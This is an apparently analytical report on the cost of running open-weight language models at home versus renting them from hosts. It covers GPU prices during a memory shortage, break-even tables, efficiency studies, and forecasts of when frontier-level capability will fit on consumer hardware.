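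## Owning the hardware or renting the same capability

"Cheap" can mean a low price per use from a hosting company or no fee on one's own machine, and the two can arrive at different times. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, was probably the first closed model at the level of Qwen3.8-27B. Hosting companies could sell that level of capability from June, when the weights of the much larger GLM-5.2 came out. Owners of a 24 GB gaming card could run a model at that level from 14 August.

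Companies can host any open-weight model that fits on a home computer, so a capability should be cheap to rent at least as early as people can run it at home. Renting is also cheaper for most people. At late-2026 prices, someone who buys a new RTX 5090 only to run Qwen3.8-27B would need more than three years to recover the cost, even if the card ran eight hours a day.

### How fast rental prices fall

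The price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year, according to *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025). The paper multiplies each model's lowest listed price by the number of tokens the model used in Epoch AI's test runs. The prices come from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website, covering April 2024 to October 2025. This method gives the cost of a whole test, including the long reasoning of models with a low price per token.

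They fitted this formula to the results:

log(price) = a + b × logit(score) + c × time, where logit(score) = ln(score ÷ (1 − score))

The logit stretches the scale near 100%, so a rise from 90% to 95% counts as much as one from 50% to 68%. The coefficient c gives the yearly fall in price at a constant score, with c = −1.6 for a fivefold fall and c = −2.3 for a tenfold fall. The main estimate leaves out any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. With those models included, prices fell only about half as fast.

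Prices fell much faster for high scores. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the top band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold. SWE-bench Verified had just 21 prices, too few to rule out that the price had not fallen at all. Cottier and colleagues had earlier estimated that prices fell 10- to 1,000-fold a year, but they measured the price per token, which misses the extra tokens that reasoning models write.

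Competition among hosting companies and cheaper data-centre chips explain part of the fall. Gundlach and colleagues tried to remove both effects by looking only at open-weight models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. That left about a threefold fall a year, which they attribute to better algorithms. This part should also help people at home, since a more efficient model needs less computation to do the same job on the card they already have.

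Anthropic charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an earlier flagship. Six months later, Qwen3 14B matched its scores on GPQA Diamond and MMLU-Pro. In August 2025, the hosted price of Qwen3 14B was $0.06 per million input tokens and $0.124 per million output tokens, according to the price list in *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025).

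Output was therefore about 120 times cheaper per token, but the saving per question is smaller because Qwen3 14B generates reasoning tokens before it answers. If Claude uses 500 tokens and Qwen3 14B uses 5,000, Claude's answer costs 0.75 cents and Qwen3 14B's costs 0.06 cents, a 12-fold difference. Qwen3 14B also fits on a gaming card, so people could run a model of that level at home as soon as they could rent it from a hosting provider.

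### The memory shortage and the price of a card

Graphics cards have become much more expensive over the same period. Nvidia launched the 32 GB RTX 5090 at $1,999. By August 2026 the cheapest one in the US cost $4,288, according to Tom's Hardware's *GPU prices keep surging in 2026* (2026). On 8 November, TechRadar's *Nvidia's RTX 5090 disappears from Lenovo and HP* reported one on Amazon for $7,679.80. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090 stock returns to Newegg with 21 models* reported that when the retailer Newegg restocked that month, its cheapest air-cooled cards cost at least three times the launch price, or about $6,000.

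Smaller cards have also become more expensive. The US price of the 16 GB RTX 5060 Ti rose from $400 to $500 between November 2025 and February 2026, according to TechSpot's *GPU Pricing Update* (2026). Prices then rose 35% in three months, according to TechSpot's *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026), which tracks the cheapest card in stock in each of 10 countries.

AI data centres compete for the same limited supply of memory chips. According to Tom's Hardware, Nvidia gives its memory to whichever products earn the most per gigabyte, which makes some cards very hard to find.

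The time a capability takes to fit in a fixed amount of memory differs from the time it takes to fit a fixed budget, because hardware prices change. When Epoch AI published its gaming-card study in August 2025, an RTX 5090 cost less than $2,500. In late November 2026, that budget bought a 16 GB RTX 5080. *This $1799 MSI RTX 5080 is the cheapest we've seen all week* (Kampman, 2026) lists one at $1,799. The standard 4-bit copy of Qwen3.8-27B takes 17.1 GB, so it doesn't fit on that card. Kim's 3-bit copy does, but as of late 2026 few people have tested it.

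### When a card pays for itself

The time a card takes to pay for itself is:

days = price of the card ÷ (daily rental bill − daily electricity bill)

On 24 November, 23 companies offered hosted access to Qwen3.8-27B through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes each request to one of them, at $0.449 to $3.20 per million output tokens. OpenRouter's headline price on 27 November was $0.06 per million input tokens and $1.96 per million output tokens, according to overfeed.news' *Qwen adjusts pricing for three models on OpenRouter* (2026).

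The table uses that price and a $6,000 RTX 5090. It assumes that the card generates 80 tokens a second, about three quarters of what its memory bandwidth allows, that the computer draws 500 watts while generating, and that electricity costs 17 cents per kilowatt-hour. The light user asks 20 questions a day and gets 3,000 tokens back each time, including reasoning. The heavy user has a coding agent generating tokens for eight hours. An agent resends its whole context at every step, so it reads far more tokens than it writes.

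| | Light use | Heavy use |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens read per day | 10,000 | 20 million |
| Tokens written per day | 60,000 | 2.3 million |
| Rental bill per day | $0.12 | $5.72 |
| Electricity per day | $0.02 | $0.68 |
| Time to pay off a $6,000 card | over 160 years | 3.3 years |
| Time to pay off the same card at its $1,999 launch price | over 50 years | 13 months |

The light user would never recover the money. At $43 a year, the rental bill is too small for any card to beat.

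The heavy case favors buying the card, because a real agent spends part of the day reading files and waiting for tests, and because the case uses the headline price rather than the cheapest one. At OpenRouter's lowest output price, $0.449 with input at $0.063, the heavy user's bill drops to $2.29 a day and the card takes ten years to pay off. A 4-bit hosted copy, the fairest comparison with the one at home, cost $0.02 for input and $0.50 for output in October, according to *Qwen3.8 27B API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

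Cheaper machines don't help much, because they are slower. Corsair sells a small computer with an Intel workstation card for $3,999.99. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) collects tests in which it generated 19.8 tokens a second. Running eight hours a day, it would produce 570,000 tokens daily, which would cost $1.12 to rent. Even ignoring the costs of electricity and input tokens, the computer would take almost ten years to pay for itself.

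For someone who already owns a suitable gaming card, writing a million tokens costs about 30 cents in electricity, less than any of the hosted output prices above. Apple's chips use even less power. TerminalBytes' *Run Qwen3.8 27B locally* (2026) recorded 64 watts for a Mac Studio's graphics chip and 6 watts for its processor while the model was writing, which comes to about 10 cents of electricity over an eight-hour day. People who bought an RTX 5090 at launch could probably also resell it at a profit in late 2026, but someone who buys one at $6,000 risks a loss if the shortage ends.

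### How many questions a home model can answer

The break-even calculation assumes the home model is good enough for the work. Saad-Falcon and colleagues, from Stanford University and the hosting company Together AI, tested how often this is true for single questions. They gave just over a million questions to more than 20 models that use at most 20 billion parameters per token, including Alibaba's Qwen3, OpenAI's gpt-oss, Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4.0. They also tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

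Half a million of the questions were prompts people had sent to ChatGPT, from a collection called WildChat. Another half a million were reasoning questions, mostly in science and maths, from NaturalReasoning. The rest came from MMLU-Pro and from SuperGPQA, a graduate-level exam in 285 subjects. For the ChatGPT prompts, a language model compared each local answer with one by Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, and a win or a tie counted as success. The other three sets have known answers.

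| Questions | Number | gpt-oss-120B alone | Best local model for each question |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 500,000 | 88.9% | 97.8% |
| NaturalReasoning | 500,000 | 64.9% | 88.3% |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,000 | 80.4% | 92.4% |
| SuperGPQA | 26,500 | 51.5% | 77.0% |
| *Overall, as reported* | | about 71% | 88.7% |

The paper's main result, 88.7%, counts a question as answered if any of the local models got it right. Nobody using these models could get that score, because they wouldn't know in advance which model to believe. The score is also partly luck. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, and if 20 models picked at random among ten, at least one would be right 88% of the time (1 − 0.9^20). Real models do much better than chance, but the same effect explains how the local models together beat the best of the three closed models on reasoning questions.

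The 71% for a single model, gpt-oss-120B, is a better guide. That model counts as local here because it uses few parameters per token, but it needs a laptop with 128 GB of memory. The smaller gpt-oss-20B, which fits on a gaming card, answered about 67%. On an iPhone 16 Pro, a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-4B answered 38% of a smaller set of questions and took 37 seconds for each.

Models that run at home handle everyday requests much better than technical ones. GPT-5 answered 82.9% of the NaturalReasoning questions, 18 percentage points more than gpt-oss-120B. A tie with Qwen3-235B on WildChat doesn't show that the answer was as good as GPT-5's.

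Saad-Falcon and colleagues repeated the test with the best local model and device of each year. They measured efficiency as "intelligence per watt", the share of questions answered correctly divided by the average power in watts. The last column of the table is the average power implied by the share of correct answers and the intelligence per watt.

| Year | Model and device | Memory | Questions answered | Accuracy per watt | Implied power |
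|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Mixtral 8x7B on a Quadro RTX 6000 | 24 GB | 23.2% | 0.00079 | 293 W |
| 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B on an RTX 6000 Ada | 48 GB | 48.7% | 0.00180 | 271 W |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-120B on an Apple M4 Max | 128 GB | 71.3% | 0.00418 | 171 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 1.7. Energy per question improved even faster because newer devices also finish sooner.

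The growth from 23% to 71% overstates what an owner of a single device would have seen, because memory grew more than fivefold between the devices compared. The 2024 entry is also low because the limit of 20 billion active parameters rules out dense models such as Llama 3.3 70B, which Willison ran on a 64 GB laptop that December.

### What single questions leave out

A single question doesn't test whether a model can keep track of a conversation, use tools, or recover from its own mistakes over a long task. Saad-Falcon and colleagues also dropped chat prompts longer than 32,000 characters (about 8,000 tokens), so their test barely covers work with long documents.

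A small check covered 245 longer tasks. MiniMax-M2.5, a large mixture-of-experts model compressed to fit on the Mac, completed 14% of the general assistant jobs and 38% of the command-line jobs. The full-precision copy in a data centre did about two percentage points better on each set and was 11 times faster. Compression and home hardware therefore reduced accuracy only slightly, but even the best of the models run at home failed most of the longer tasks. A home model that can answer seven in ten questions can do far less than seven-tenths of the work that people give to AI.

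### Why a shared server costs less per user

Data-centre chips got more accuracy per watt than Apple's M4 Max when each ran the same models one request at a time, according to Saad-Falcon and colleagues. Nvidia's B200 got 1.4 times as much, and a specialized chip from SambaNova got up to 1.8 times as much. The data-centre chips also finished faster, so their lead in accuracy per unit of energy was larger, at 1.6 to 2.3 times for the B200 and 6.5 to 7.4 times for the SambaNova chip.

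The 1.4 figure may understate the Mac's efficiency. The paper's scores imply that the M4 Max drew about 350 watts while running the Qwen3 models, but TerminalBytes recorded 64 watts on an M3 Ultra, a larger chip. If the M4 Max draws closer to 64 watts, it would beat the B200 on accuracy per watt when each serves one user.

Data centres, however, serve many users at once. When 64 requests shared each reading of the weights, the B200's power rose from 255 to 883 watts, or about 14 watts per request. The energy for one question to Qwen3-8B fell from 6,449 joules to 548. The M4 Max used about 15,000 joules by the paper's figures. At 64 watts it would use about 2,700, still five times as much as the shared B200. These figures imply that each user of the shared chip waits longer, about 40 seconds per question instead of 25.

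Sharing also increases the total output of small machines. In the tests that Voltgrid News collected, a mini PC from ASUS generated 13.1 tokens a second for one request and a total of 40.0 for eight at once. A family or small office could therefore pay off a machine about three times as fast as one person, if they kept it busy.

A shared server's other advantage is that it rarely sits idle. In the break-even calculation, the light user's card runs for about 12 minutes a day, but its owner pays for all 24 hours. A hosting company can fill the idle time with other customers' requests, and some companies pass on part of the saving. Doubleword's price list has Qwen3.8-27B at $3.00 per million output tokens for an immediate answer and $1.50 if the customer can wait up to 24 hours.

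Some users could run small models on their own hardware for easy questions and rent a larger model for the rest. Saad-Falcon and colleagues simulated this for a day of 80 million questions, with software choosing between small models on Macs and Qwen3-235B in a data centre. If the software judged 80% of the questions correctly, the total cost was 59% lower than sending everything to the large model. Most of that saving came from using smaller models, though, which a hosting company can also do on its own servers.

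### What owners get for the money

Owning rarely saves money, so most people who buy hardware for this must have another reason, most obviously privacy. The owner of the Mac Studio at TerminalBytes uses Qwen3.8-27B to rename and file scanned documents, which many people would not want to send to a company they don't know. Some organizations can't. In November 2026 OpenRouter did not offer the model through its service that keeps requests inside the European Union, so a European firm with strict data rules would have had to find another host or run its own copy.

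A home model also works without an internet connection, such as on a plane or where coverage is poor, but it then can't search the web for facts it lacks.

Ownership also protects against a provider's decisions. A company can raise its prices, change a model or withdraw it, while a downloaded copy stays the same for as long as the computer works. Rental prices for open models move a lot. OpenRouter's prices for Qwen3.8-27B changed 20 times in 91 days, according to overfeed.news, and the input price ranged from $0.025 to $0.425. But these decisions matter less for open-weight models than for closed ones, because a customer can switch to another host. Someone who rents an open model can also download the weights and buy the hardware only if every host stops offering it.

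Renters get speeds that owners can't buy. One company on OpenRouter's list served Qwen3.8-27B at 902 tokens a second for $1.49 per million output tokens. Its speed was more than ten times the 80 tokens a second assumed for the RTX 5090.

When people run a model at home, the provider also can't see what they do with it. Saad-Falcon and colleagues list this among the risks of local AI, since a hosting company can refuse harmful requests or close an account and the developer of a downloaded model can't. The price of a card matters much less to someone who wants to avoid monitoring than it does in the break-even calculation, and they may be willing to pay $6,000 for a card that will never pay for itself.

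## Forecasts for the strongest models of 2026

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and large open-weight models have already caught up with it. Raschka's dates put Fable 5's score on the Progress Index between 323 and 337. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, just under five months after Fable 5 came out. Amazon's Ergo scored 323 on 1 December, level with Fable 5 or slightly behind it.

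Models that fit on a gaming graphics card are further behind. Qwen3.8-27B solved 42% of DeepSWE's long coding tasks, compared with 70% for Fable 5. Several published forecasts of when a home computer will close that gap range from the end of 2027 to early 2029.

### Who expects what, and how they got there

In July 2026 a member of LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models at home, measured how long three earlier levels of capability took to reach home computers. GPT-3's level took 37 months, GPT-3.5's took 17 and GPT-4's took 24, an average of 26 months. The member projected that Fable 5's level would reach high-end consumer hardware in July 2028, 25 months after the model's release.

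*The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026), a conference talk by the founder of the local-AI company Osmantic, bases its forecast on model size instead. Osman started with the open-weight GLM-5.2, which has 744 billion parameters, and applied the densing law's finding that the number of parameters needed for a given level of ability halves every three and a half months. He called his forecast date conservative.

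In *Mythos-class models will diffuse throughout the world by 2029*, Pateder uses the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index to forecast when models that fit in each size of memory will reach each level of capability. Pateder assumes that open-weight models trail closed ones by about four months, and adds a lower line for models that an average laptop can hold. The dates are for equal benchmark scores, and Pateder expects equal performance in real work 6 to 12 months later.

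In a post that Hesam (2026) shared in August, Yuchen Jin compared two gaming PCs. In 2024, a PC with an RTX 4090 ran Llama 3 70B at about 2 tokens a second. In 2026, one with an RTX 5090 ran DeepSeek V4 Flash, which is four times as large, at about 24 tokens a second. *The LLM Time Machine*, a web page from April 2026, extrapolates the scores of the best models for a 128 GB MacBook Pro.

| Forecast | Level to be matched | Hardware | Date |
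|---|---|---|---|
| LocalLLaMA post | Claude Fable 5 | high-end consumer hardware | July 2028 |
| Osman | GLM-5.2 | one RTX 5090 (32 GB) | late 2027 |
| Pateder | Claude Fable 5, on benchmarks | 16 GB of memory | early 2029 |
| Jin | Claude Fable 5 | a gaming PC | end of 2027 |
| *The LLM Time Machine* | the closed models of the day, on standard benchmarks | 128 GB laptop | April 2028 |

The Chinese technology site ifanr (爱范儿) thought it was too early to set a date for running Fable 5 on a MacBook. Its article *把 Fable 5 装进 MacBook，还要多久* (2026) called the idea too optimistic for now, because computing power, electricity use and compression were all orders of magnitude away from what was needed.

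### How 25 months fits with lags under a year

Epoch AI put the lag for a gaming card at 6 to 12 months, and Qwen3.8-27B matched a closed model on the Intelligence Index after about five months. The LocalLLaMA average is two to five times as long, mostly because it measures something else.

Epoch AI tracked a frontier that moves up in small steps every few months, while the LocalLLaMA post measured how long a whole class of model took to arrive. Willison's judgements about his laptop also go by class, and they give similar lags of 21 months for GPT-4 class and about 33 months for GPT-3 class, the latter counted from when OpenAI opened access to GPT-3.

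A class is also harder to match than a single test, because a model has to do well at everything. Gemma 2 27B matched GPT-4 on science questions and in blind votes but was ten points behind it on MMLU. Requiring a match on MMLU as well gives a later date. A 24-month lag from GPT-4's release would end in March 2025, nine months after Gemma 2 27B came out.

The device matters too: ChatGPT's level took about 12 months to reach a good laptop and 17 to reach a phone.

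GPT-3's 37 months is probably the least useful figure for forecasting. GPT-3 came out in 2020, when developers rarely published the weights of strong models, and Meta's LLaMA, the first model of that level that Willison could run, was not released until 2023. Much of the wait was for someone to publish weights, whereas Fable 5 has had open-weight rivals since November. Leaving out GPT-3 lowers the average to about 20 months, which would move the projection to February 2028.

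### Whether density keeps doubling

Epoch AI estimates that a 32 GB card holds about 40 billion parameters at 4 bits, so GLM-5.2 would have to shrink 18.6-fold to fit. At the densing law's rate, that is 4.2 halvings, or just under 15 months. Osman allowed 17 to 18 months, which left some margin.

Osman's forecast was far too cautious on the Intelligence Index. Qwen3.8-27B, which fits on a smaller card than the one he named, scored one point below GLM-5.2 two months after GLM-5.2 came out. In an earlier forecast, from December 2025, he predicted that models of Claude Opus 4.5's quality would run on one 96 GB workstation card. He told his audience that this also came true early, by March, but he named no test for it.

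The law is a much weaker guide to factual knowledge. At the improvement rate Li measured for models of a fixed size, a model that fits on a gaming card would take more than 20 years to match Fable 5's score on his obscure questions. A forecast of "Fable 5's level" therefore covers reasoning and coding, though search can supply some of the missing knowledge.

### Whether home memory grows

Pateder called the forecast conservative because it assumed no improvement in laptops. But laptops could get worse as the memory shortage pushes ordinary ones from 16 GB back to 8 GB. The newest 14-inch MacBook Pro still starts at 16 GB and costs $1,999, according to Tsai.

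The MacBook Pro's memory limit has been 128 GB since 2023, and the October 2026 line-up did not bring a new chip at the top end. Apple's *MacBook Pro with Liquid Retina XDR Display* lists the M6 only for the 14-inch model and keeps the M5 Max above it. 爱范儿 cited a Bloomberg report that Apple would skip the M6 Pro and M6 Max and go straight to an M7 designed for AI in 2027. Such reports are a weak basis for a forecast, since the same article gave an expected memory bandwidth of 200 GB/s for the basic M6, which arrived with 153 or 170 GB/s.

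A Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory costs $22,299 (MacRumors, *Mac Studio With M5 Ultra Now Available With 512GB RAM for $22,299*, 28 October 2026). That is enough memory for GLM-5.2, which would take about 400 GB at 4 bits. Ergo, which Raschka's model gallery lists at 1.1 trillion parameters, would be too large at 4 bits, at about 590 GB, but would fit at 3 bits, at a little over 400 GB. If the 3-bit copy keeps its ability, this desktop can, on paper, already hold a model close to Fable 5's level.

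The other way around the memory limit is to leave most of the model on disk. Ferreira (2026), in *Colibrì proof-of-concept gains frontier-level 1.5-TB AI model*, described software that runs a 1.5 TB model with 25 GB of memory, but slowly. A rough calculation for GLM-5.2 shows why. The model uses 40 billion parameters per token, or about 22 GB at 4 bits. A fast disk reads perhaps 10 GB a second, so each token would take about two seconds if nothing were already in memory, and 20,000 tokens of reasoning would take about 12 hours. Disk space is not an obstacle, since Apple now offers a MacBook Pro with up to 16 TB of storage (Charlton, 2026, *New MacBook Pro Offers Up to 16TB of Storage, Double Previous Limit*).

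Jin's forecast depends more on the PC's main memory (RAM) than on its graphics card. DeepSeek V4 Flash needs about 153 GB at 4 bits, so most of it sits in RAM. Under the densing law, a model of that size would reach Ergo's level around June 2027, well before Jin's deadline. The owner would still need well over 100 GB of RAM during a shortage.

### Whether open teachers keep appearing

This assumption has already largely come true for Fable 5's level of capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 55 on the Intelligence Index in October, against 53 for Claude Fable 5.1, and Moonshot released its weights by 4 November, as promised (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). Developers of small models can now train on the model's full reasoning.

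Forecasts for later models depend more on whether developers keep publishing weights. The American government considered restricting open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026). ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes several hypothetical scenarios in which a Chinese model matches Mythos's ability. In one, the developer publishes the weights as usual, and in another, only laboratories and government ministries have the model. If withholding weights became normal, small models would have to learn from closed models, and Anthropic has paused general release of its new ones.

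### Whether the benchmark still separates models

Most of these forecasts extrapolate from test scores, and several have already run into the limits of the tests. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* projects an Intelligence Index score of roughly 75 by May 2027 on a 128 GB laptop, based on a doubling every 10.7 months. These figures are inconsistent, because doubling at that rate from 47 gives about 102 after a year, above the scale's maximum of 100.

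The April 2027 entry in *The LLM Time Machine* puts the best local model at about 90% or more on both MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, with closed models moving "similarly". Two models that both score over 90% may differ greatly in ability without these benchmarks measuring the difference. Local and closed models could well be level on every such benchmark by April 2028 even if a home computer still can't do the same work. Dborin extrapolated that open-weight models would reach parity on 3 December 2026, but that date has passed and a three-month gap remained.

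Pateder's forecast uses version 4 of the index, which Artificial Analysis has since replaced. Qwen3.8-27B's score fell from 52 to 20 when the index moved to harder tests, and Fable 5.1's October score of 53 is apparently on the new scale. Anyone checking the forecast in 2029 will have to choose between the old version, which small models have learned to pass, and a new one on which they look much further behind.

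### One projection, two assumptions

The simplest projection adds a past lag to 9 June 2026. GPT-4-level capability took 15 months to reach a 24 GB gaming card or a 64 GB laptop, and 27 to 29 months to reach a phone.

The alternative is that the lag grows with the memory a capability needs. A capability that takes a trillion parameters in its first open-weight form has further to shrink than one that takes 400 billion, and the computer at home is no larger. With the densing law's halving time, that gives:

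date at home = date of open weights + 3.5 months × log₂(open model's parameters ÷ parameters that fit at home)

Ergo is a convenient starting point because its size is known and it is roughly at Fable 5's level. Fitting that capability on a 24 GB card requires cutting the size by a factor of about 41 (1,100 ÷ 27). That is 5.3 halvings, which would take 18.7 months from 1 December 2026.

| Device | Parameters at 4 bits | If GPT-4's lag repeats | If the lag grows with size |
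|---|---|---|---|
| 64 GB laptop | 70 billion | September 2027 | January 2028 |
| 24 GB gaming card | 27 billion | September 2027 | June 2028 |
| Phone | 4 billion | September to November 2028 | April 2029 |

The dates for the card differ by nine months. For a 16 GB laptop, which can hold a model of about 14 billion parameters, the formula gives October 2028, close to Pateder's forecast of early 2029.

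The forecasts from the two assumptions differ more with each generation of models. The largest leading open-weight models grew from 405 billion parameters in July 2024 to 2.8 trillion in July 2026, or about 1.4 doublings a year. If that growth continued and the memory of home hardware stayed the same, the lag under the second assumption would increase by almost five months every year. The capability of a frontier model released in June 2028 would reach a gaming card in September 2029 if the lag is constant, and in spring 2031 if it grows. Doubling the memory of home hardware would bring the later date forward by only three and a half months.

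The second rule's forecasts are also very sensitive to the halving time. If density doubled every seven months instead, a model at Fable 5's level would first run on the 24 GB card in January 2030 and on a phone in August 2031.

Past cases don't clearly favour either rule. For GPT-4, with an estimated 1.8 trillion parameters, the formula gives 21 months to a match on a 24 GB card. That is between the 15 months on votes and science questions and the 24 months in the LocalLLaMA post. The formula does badly on the Intelligence Index, where it would have predicted 18 months from Kimi K2.5 to a match on a gaming card. Qwen3.6 27B took less than three. Large open-weight models often have far less capability per parameter than the best models of their time, so a small model has less catching up to do than the difference in size suggests.

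A model running on a gaming card could well match Fable 5 on some well-known tests in the first half of 2027. For the long coding jobs that people pay to use Fable 5 for, 2028 seems a better guess, though it is based on only three past classes of model and one disputed law.

### Edge0-145B

On 12 November 2026, Edge0 (2026) published the weights of Edge0-145B, a mixture-of-experts model with 145 billion parameters that it says runs on a laptop at more than 80 tokens a second. Edge0 reports that the model scored 86.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 64.6% on DeepSWE 1.1, compared with Fable 5's published scores of 84.6% and 70.0%, though the DeepSWE versions may differ. If Edge0's figures are accurate, a model running on a laptop came close to Fable 5 on coding in five months, and Jin's prediction was more than a year too cautious.

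The design is meant to ease the memory limit. Each group of 64 experts shares two large matrices, and each expert adds only a small set of parameters, so there is less to store and move. Each step uses about 10 billion parameters. Frequently used experts stay in graphics memory, a library of about 40 GB sits in system memory, and about 48 GB of vocabulary data stays on disk until the model needs it. The vocabulary data resembles the lookup tables in Google's phone models.

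The speed is believable on the best hardware. Ten billion parameters at 4 bits take up about 5.4 GB, which must be read for each token, so an M5 Max could generate at most 114 tokens a second. An M5 Pro would be limited to 57 unless the software produces several tokens each time it reads the weights. Edge0 does this with speculative decoding, in which the model checks a batch of guessed tokens at once.

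Edge0's peak memory figure of 29 GB is harder to explain, because a MacBook has a single pool of memory and a 40 GB library doesn't fit in 29 GB. Perhaps the peak counts only part of the library, or comes from a PC with a separate graphics card. According to KIberblick's *Edge0-145B* (2026), Edge0 doesn't specify the laptop it measured but gives one with 48 GB as an example. Edge0 also reports typical power of about 120 watts, which would drain a 100 watt-hour laptop battery in less than an hour.

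KIberblick, a German site about AI, also found that most of the scores come from Edge0's own tests and only a few, including GPQA, come from Artificial Analysis. Edge0 had not yet published the technical report that would let others repeat its measurements. The model builds on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and its licence requires separate permission to sell it or host it for others, which rules out the cheap hosted copies that testers often use.

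Outside testers' Terminal-Bench scores for Qwen3.8-27B were 10 and 14 points below Alibaba's. If Edge0-145B's score fell as much in outside tests, it would be between 72% and 77%, clearly below Fable 5's. That would still roughly match the 73% Alibaba reported for Qwen3.8-27B, and Edge0-145B writes faster on the same laptop. On facts, Li's line predicts about 58% for a model with 145 billion parameters, compared with 81% for Fable 5. Edge0-145B might score lower than that if the tables on the disk hold little knowledge.
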